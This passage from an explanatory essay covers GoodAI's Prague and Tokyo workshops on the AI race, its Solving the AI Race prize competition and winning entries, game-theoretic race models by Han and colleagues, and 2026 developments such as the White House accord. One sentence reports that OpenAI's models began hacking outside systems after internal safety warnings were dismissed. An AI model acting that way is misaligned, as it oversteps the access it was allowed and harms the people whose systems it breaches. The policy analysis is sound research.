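**Narrow AI gradually becomes general.** Power shifts slowly, and companies set up a consortium for the safety of narrow AI, where future developers of general AI learn to trust each other. Companies that work only on general AI, which would have included GoodAI, might be left out. As machines take over more jobs, governments raise more money to support people, possibly through a universal basic income. When general AI arrives, the outcome again depends on what its creator wants.

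GoodAI concluded that collaboration, particularly some sort of safety consortium, was one of the keys to avoiding doomsday or a war between AIs. Its own map gives this only limited support, because a consortium there is neither enough for a good outcome nor always necessary. In the first scenario, the consortium helps people survive only if the AI happens to improve slowly. In the third, a consortium exists but the ending still depends on the creator's motives. In the second, a monopolist working in secret can choose to share, which leads to abundance without a consortium.

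The map also leaves out the ways a consortium could fail, such as a member breaking the agreement, an outsider overtaking the group or a dominant company using it to shut out competitors. It gives no probabilities, so the number of good and bad endings doesn't show how likely they are. GoodAI presented the map as a few vivid examples and admitted that finding the right incentives to cooperate remained one of the biggest challenges. The case for a consortium depends on those incentives, but the map assumes them whenever companies decide to collaborate.

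On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each company still gains as much from going faster. The accord falls well short of "United AI", partly because all six signatories are American.

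According to Axios' *First look*, the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Companies in several countries would advance slowly and openly, and superintelligence would be delayed until 2040.

### The Tokyo assumptions in 2026

Much of what the Tokyo workshop group expected had arrived by 2026, well before the fifteen-year mark in 2032. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading competitors, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a commercial "race to the bottom" and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* also describe a race between the two countries.

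Companies are also openly pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Amodei's second essay on the subject proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

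The Tokyo group was right to expect a widely recognised race, but too cautious about when it would begin. Whether the winner will gain a lead that others cannot close is still in dispute. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a slight advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) reports that the think tank RAND has advised the US government to keep its options open because the path to superintelligence is so uncertain.

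The three paths have held up less well. The group expected a single powerful general system to accompany a monopoly, and a collection of narrow systems to accompany a balance of power. So far, several companies have built broadly capable models at the same time, without a monopoly. The assumption that general AI would need a large, well-funded project looks much more accurate. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026.

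Basu also cites a *New York Times* report, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This finding is directly relevant to the fear behind both workshops.

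## The Solving the AI Race competition and later use of the institute's work

The Prague and Tokyo workshops were partly preparation for a prize competition on the AI race. GoodAI ran the competition as the second round of the General AI Challenge, which it had launched in February 2017 to draw outsiders into research on human-level AI. The company set aside $5 million in prizes for the whole challenge, according to GoodAI's *AI Challenge*.

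### The first round

Entrants in the first round had to build an AI agent that could learn gradually. For training, GoodAI chose Facebook's CommAI-env, which Rosa and Feyereisl had called more limited, over its own School for AI. Quartz's *There's $5 million in prize money to build Facebook's vision* described the contest as a collaboration with the Facebook researchers. Agents were judged on how efficiently they learned to solve new problems and earned nothing extra for skill at familiar ones.

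More than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but GoodAI received only 13 submissions. GoodAI's *General AI Challenge Round 1 results evaluation* records that eight of them included an agent. *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reported that no agent completed the set of tasks designed to test gradual learning. The jury therefore named no winner. It split the $7,000 second prize for the best idea among four finalists: Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut who ran a robotics company; Andrés del Campo Novales, a Microsoft engineer who had worked on his entry for over 150 hours on evenings and weekends; Andreas Ipp, a physicist; and Susumu Katayama, who had spent fifteen years on software that writes programs.

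Rosa promised to continue the gradual learning round in 2018. This seems not to have happened, since GoodAI counts only two rounds in the whole Challenge. The two rounds paid out $22,000 in cash, less than 0.5% of the fund.

### Rules and judges of the second round

Rosa first announced that the second round would start in November 2017. By the time the Tokyo report came out, Rosa and colleagues had moved the launch to 18 January 2018. The round stayed open until 18 May.

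The competition asked for ways to deal with the two dangers raised at the workshops, that developers would neglect safety and that only a select few would benefit. The rules, set out in GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, allowed entrants to propose a policy for immediate use, answer a specific question about the race, or suggest a better way of studying it. They could also submit an analytical framework or a roadmap. Each entry needed a summary of at most two pages and could include a paper of any length.

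The judges gave each entry a score from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

- **Impact:** how far it could raise the chances of a good future for humanity
- **Feasibility:** how practical it would be to carry out
- **Acceptance:** how likely the actors in the race were to agree to it
- **Integrity:** how ethical it was, including whether it put any actor at a disadvantage
- **Novelty:** whether anyone had suggested it before

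Some of the criteria conflicted. A treaty with heavy penalties might do a lot of good if it came into force, but few developers would publicly pledge to it. More would pledge to a mild code of conduct, but it might do little good. There was also no separate criterion for whether an agreement could withstand cheating, which is the usual reason agreements between rivals fail.

The competition was originally meant to have an expert jury and a business jury, but GoodAI names only one panel in its announcement of the finalists, so the business jury probably never met. The five judges were Rosa, Roman Yampolskiy, Virginia Dignum of TU Delft, Danit Gal of Keio University, and Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at the investment company Zeroth.ai. At least three had ties to the organisers. Rosa was paying for the competition, Yampolskiy advised the institute, and he and Dignum sat on the Challenge's advisory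 board.

According to Rosa (2018, *Solving the AI Race finalists*), the judges saw anonymised entries and scored them independently before meeting to add up the results. But GoodAI's staff read all the submissions first and drew up the shortlist, so the company decided which entries the panel would see. Anonymity was also imperfect, because one eventual winner, Gordon Worley, had posted a summary of his proposal on a public forum in March under almost the same title as his entry (Worley, 2018, *Avoiding AI Races Through Self-Regulation*).

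### The results

The round attracted 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions, over four times as many as the first round. This is hardly surprising, as an essay takes less work than a learning agent. GoodAI announced six prizes on 18 July 2018:

| Entrants | Entry | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Kesavan Athimoolam | Solving the Artificial Intelligence Race | $3,000 |
| Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger | Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem | $3,000 |
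| Ehrik Aldana | A Theory of International AI Coordination | $3,000 |
| David Klimek | Framework for managing risks related to emergence of AI/AGI | $2,000 |
| Gordon Worley | Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation | $2,000 |
| Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho | The AI Engineers' Guild | $2,000 |

GoodAI's *Round results* lists Klimek twice, once among the top three and once among the runners-up. The first listing is a mistake. The biography below it is evidently Denkenberger's, since it describes an engineering professor in Alaska who co-founded a charity for feeding people after disasters. Counting Klimek twice would also bring the prizes to $18,000, but GoodAI paid $15,000.

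The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution. Rosa said that this stage had aimed to gather a diverse pool of ideas, and that the next round would probably focus on measurable targets and on testing whether solutions held up. There was no third round, so nobody carried out those tests. Yampolskiy invited the entrants to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* on coordination and strategy for superintelligence.

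### Aldana: which game are the countries playing?

At least two of the entries later appeared outside the competition. The *Yale Review of International Studies* published Aldana's essay, which concerns two countries, presumably the United States and China, deciding whether to join an agreement that sets and enforces safety standards for AI. Each can cooperate, or defect by developing AI outside the agreement.

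Aldana (2018), in *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, argues that nobody can choose a sensible strategy without first knowing how the two sides rank the possible outcomes. There are four cases:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Each side would most like to defect while the other cooperates, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.
- **Chicken.** The temptation to defect is the same, but joint defection is the worst outcome of all.
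- **Deadlock.** Both sides prefer joint defection to joint cooperation, so there is little for negotiators to work with.
- **Stag Hunt.** Joint cooperation is everybody's first choice.

A country's payoff is its expected benefit from AI minus its expected harm. In Aldana's example of Chicken, each country values a beneficial AI at 10 and puts the harm from a dangerous one at 9. Each thinks a project run by one country alone is equally likely to turn out well or badly. A joint project has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of harm, and the two countries share its benefits equally.

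If both countries cooperate, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6. If one country also secretly runs its own project, it adds an expected benefit of 5 and an expected harm of 4.5, which raises its payoff to 4.1. Its partner gets the extra harm without the benefit, so its payoff falls to −0.9. If both defect, each gets −4.

A country gains only 0.5 by cheating on a cooperative partner, and that gain depends on how much harm the countries expect. If they put the harm at 11 instead of 9, a secret project would add 5 in benefit and 5.5 in harm, which would leave the cheating country worse off. This is the basis of Aldana's most practical suggestion, which is to persuade the public and political leaders that the catastrophic risks are real. Other policies could change other parts of the calculation, such as how an agreement divides the benefits.

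The essay is less reliable on the Stag Hunt, the case Aldana recommends aiming for. Aldana writes that cooperating is the dominant strategy there, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other side does. In a true Stag Hunt it isn't, because a country that expects its rival to defect does better by defecting too. The numerical example isn't a true Stag Hunt, since one country gets −4.91 by cooperating alone and −10.1 if both defect, and so should cooperate whatever its rival does. Cooperation is therefore easier to reach in the example than in a real Stag Hunt, where two governments that both want an agreement can still fail to reach one because they don't trust each other.

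Aldana also acknowledges that the theory has only two actors and leaves out repeated dealings between them, and that even the governments concerned could hardly put numbers on their own beliefs. The theory is more useful for showing what a negotiator would need to find out than for predicting what China or the United States will do.

### Worley: a regulator set up by the industry

Worley proposed a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry creates to set its own rules. Examples include the American Medical Association and the council that certifies green buildings in the United States. Such a body could certify developers' safety work, direct money to safety research and stay independent of any one company or country.

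*Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (Worley, 2018) explains the need for self-regulation with an example of two companies that must each spend $1 trillion to develop general AI for a market worth $4 trillion. If one company develops it first, that company takes the whole market and makes a $3 trillion profit, while the other loses $1 trillion. If they tie, each makes a $1 trillion profit.

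Suppose the two companies agree to cooperate and finish together, but either can race in secret. Racing earns a company $2 trillion more whatever the other does: $3 trillion instead of $1 trillion if the other keeps its word, and $1 trillion instead of a $1 trillion loss if the other races too. If both race, each makes $1 trillion, the same as if both had cooperated. So the companies in this example have no reason of their own to regret a race. Their profits don't reflect the danger, which falls on everyone else.

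The organisation would have to make racing cost more than $2 trillion. Worley suggests combining inspections, contracts with financial penalties, public shaming, shared discoveries and the compulsory shutdown of any AI built in breach of the rules. A voluntary body would probably struggle to do this, since a company could refuse to sign a contract with penalties on that scale. Worley concedes that governments may need to enforce some of the measures, and that armies may also be in the race. The organisation might therefore need an intergovernmental partner such as the United Nations. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same difficulty, since it has no penalties.

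Worley also warns that such a body could do harm by shutting out qualified researchers, diverting money from technical work, or giving the impression that more was being done about safety than really was. The example of TrustArc, which certifies websites' privacy practices, makes this last worry more serious. Worley credits TrustArc with having kept governments outside the European Union from regulating online privacy much. That is a success for a company, but it gives anyone who thinks AI needs binding rules a reason to be wary of self-regulation.

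Worley posted *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* (2018) as a preprint in October, and a second version followed in November. The text refers to other papers "in this special issue", so it was evidently meant for Yampolskiy's journal issue.

### The other four entries

Stuttard and Slabukho also wanted a professional body, but for AI engineers. Slabukho was a student of science-fiction writing, and Stuttard was a screenwriter whose membership of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain may have suggested the idea. A guild organises workers, not employers, so it would need some power over companies that hired non-members. With that power, it could also become the closed shop that Worley warned about.

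Turchin and Denkenberger classified worldwide solutions to the problem of AI safety, and in the same year published a similar classification of catastrophic risks connected with AI in the journal *AI & Society*. Classifying the options makes gaps and overlaps easier to see, but someone still has to choose among them and persuade rivals to cooperate. Klimek, a business consultant in Prague, also offered a framework, for managing risks as AI emerges. The rules expressly allowed frameworks, so entrants could win without committing to a single policy.

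Athimoolam's entry addressed the problems of the race as a whole. Athimoolam was a freelancer trying to build a safe general AI modelled on the brain, and believed that the deep learning of the time would never lead to general AI. That belief looks much weaker now that deep learning has produced models that can do a wide range of work. The belief also matters for the race, because a developer who thinks the leading companies are on the wrong path has less reason to fear that one of them will soon win.

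### The "AI bidding war"

The later research that most clearly draws on the institute's work is by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts, who study how cooperation develops in groups. Their paper *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019) proposed a programme of research on the race and cited both of the institute's workshop reports. It cited the Tokyo report for the possibility that the winner takes all, and the Prague report for the points that a race looks different over different timescales and that rogue teams may bully others.

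Their first full model, with Francisco Santos as a further co-author, came soon afterwards in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the model, pairs of teams work through a series of development rounds towards a large prize, and each round they also earn income from their existing products. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The probability of a setback is *p* for a team that never takes precautions. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing in that round.

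Some teams always act safely, some never do, and others start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Teams tend to imitate those that earn more, so successful strategies spread.

When the prize is close, it matters far more than the income from each round. Two teams that are both safe or both unsafe finish together and share the prize, but unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. As a group, the teams are therefore better off being safe when *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

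But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Over the two kinds of opponent, an unsafe team earns 3*s*(1 − *p*) times as much as a safe team, so safety spreads only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). This is a much higher bar. If cutting corners makes a team 50% faster, the results are as follows:

| Risk of a setback | Better for the teams as a group | What most teams end up doing | Effect of enforcing safety |
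|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Taking risks | Taking risks | Harmful, because it slows useful innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Being safe | Taking risks | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Being safe | Being safe | None |

Regulation therefore helps in the middle range, where what benefits one team is bad for the group. That range widens as more teams join, because one unsafe team is enough to beat the rest. Copying a rival's behaviour often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it makes little difference here because the unsafe team is already ahead by the time a safe team retaliates.

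If the prize is far off, steady income matters more and safe teams do well. Han and colleagues find that teams may then be too cautious for their collective good, and that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

This last conclusion needs care because the model measures welfare by the teams' average earnings, which leaves out people outside the race. In the main version, a setback ruins only the team that caused it. Han and colleagues also tried sharing the setback among the competitors, which left the result for a short race unchanged. The model suits a product failure or a scandal better than the disaster the institute was worried about, in which everybody loses. A regulator would also have to know the risk in advance to tell which row of the table applies, and developers disagree about that risk.

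A later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), compares punishment with reward. In its model, a safe team can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to share knowledge, or it can help another safe team move faster. Either action also slows the team that takes it. Punishment that brings unsafe teams to a halt can make safe behaviour prevail throughout the middle range of risk, but punishment can also hold back innovation where the risk is low. In several of the cases studied, rewards encouraged safety without that drawback. These results give some support to the Tokyo group's fear of overregulation, although they also show that penalties can be useful.

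The institute's contribution to this work was modest. Han and colleagues took their description of the problem from its reports, but their mathematics came from evolutionary game theory, and they did not use the scenario maps. *To regulate or not* cites the Tokyo report as one of three sources for the statement that a race to powerful AI had begun. The report had not established this, since the workshop listed a race already under way towards general AI only as a counter-assumption.

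### The Foresight white paper and policy

In 2018 the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, held a strategy meeting on how great powers could coordinate over general AI. GoodAI's Afanasjeva and Havrda took part, Afanasjeva remotely. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the white paper that Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues wrote after the meeting, lists roadmaps and prizes among the ways to prepare for cooperation. It reproduces a GoodAI diagram of the choices facing the actors in a race and refers readers to *Avoiding the Precipice* for the explanation.

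They concluded that the competition was not a complete solution but made a valuable contribution to understanding narrower issues, such as a race in AI weapons. Their assessment is not independent, since co-author Afanasjeva directed the Challenge and co-author Yampolskiy was one of its judges.

The white paper compares AI with earlier races more fully than the Tokyo report does. Satellites can spot rocket sites and nuclear plants, but Duettmann and colleagues doubted that anyone could reliably monitor every developer of general AI, or easily tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. Private profit also gives more actors a reason to join the race. Duettmann and colleagues recommended cooperating first on concrete, low-stakes matters, so that the habits and institutions exist when they are needed. The Prague group had made nearly the same proposal a year earlier. Afanasjeva may have brought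 the idea to the meeting, but it is common enough in arms control that others there could have thought of it themselves.

None of these works reports that a government or company adopted a proposal from the workshops or the competition, but the institute's ideas did reach some officials. In August 2018, five of the prize winners discussed their entries on a panel at the Prague conference on human-level AI. GoodAI lists Irakli Beridze of the United Nations crime and justice research institute and Hava Siegelmann of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among the other speakers.
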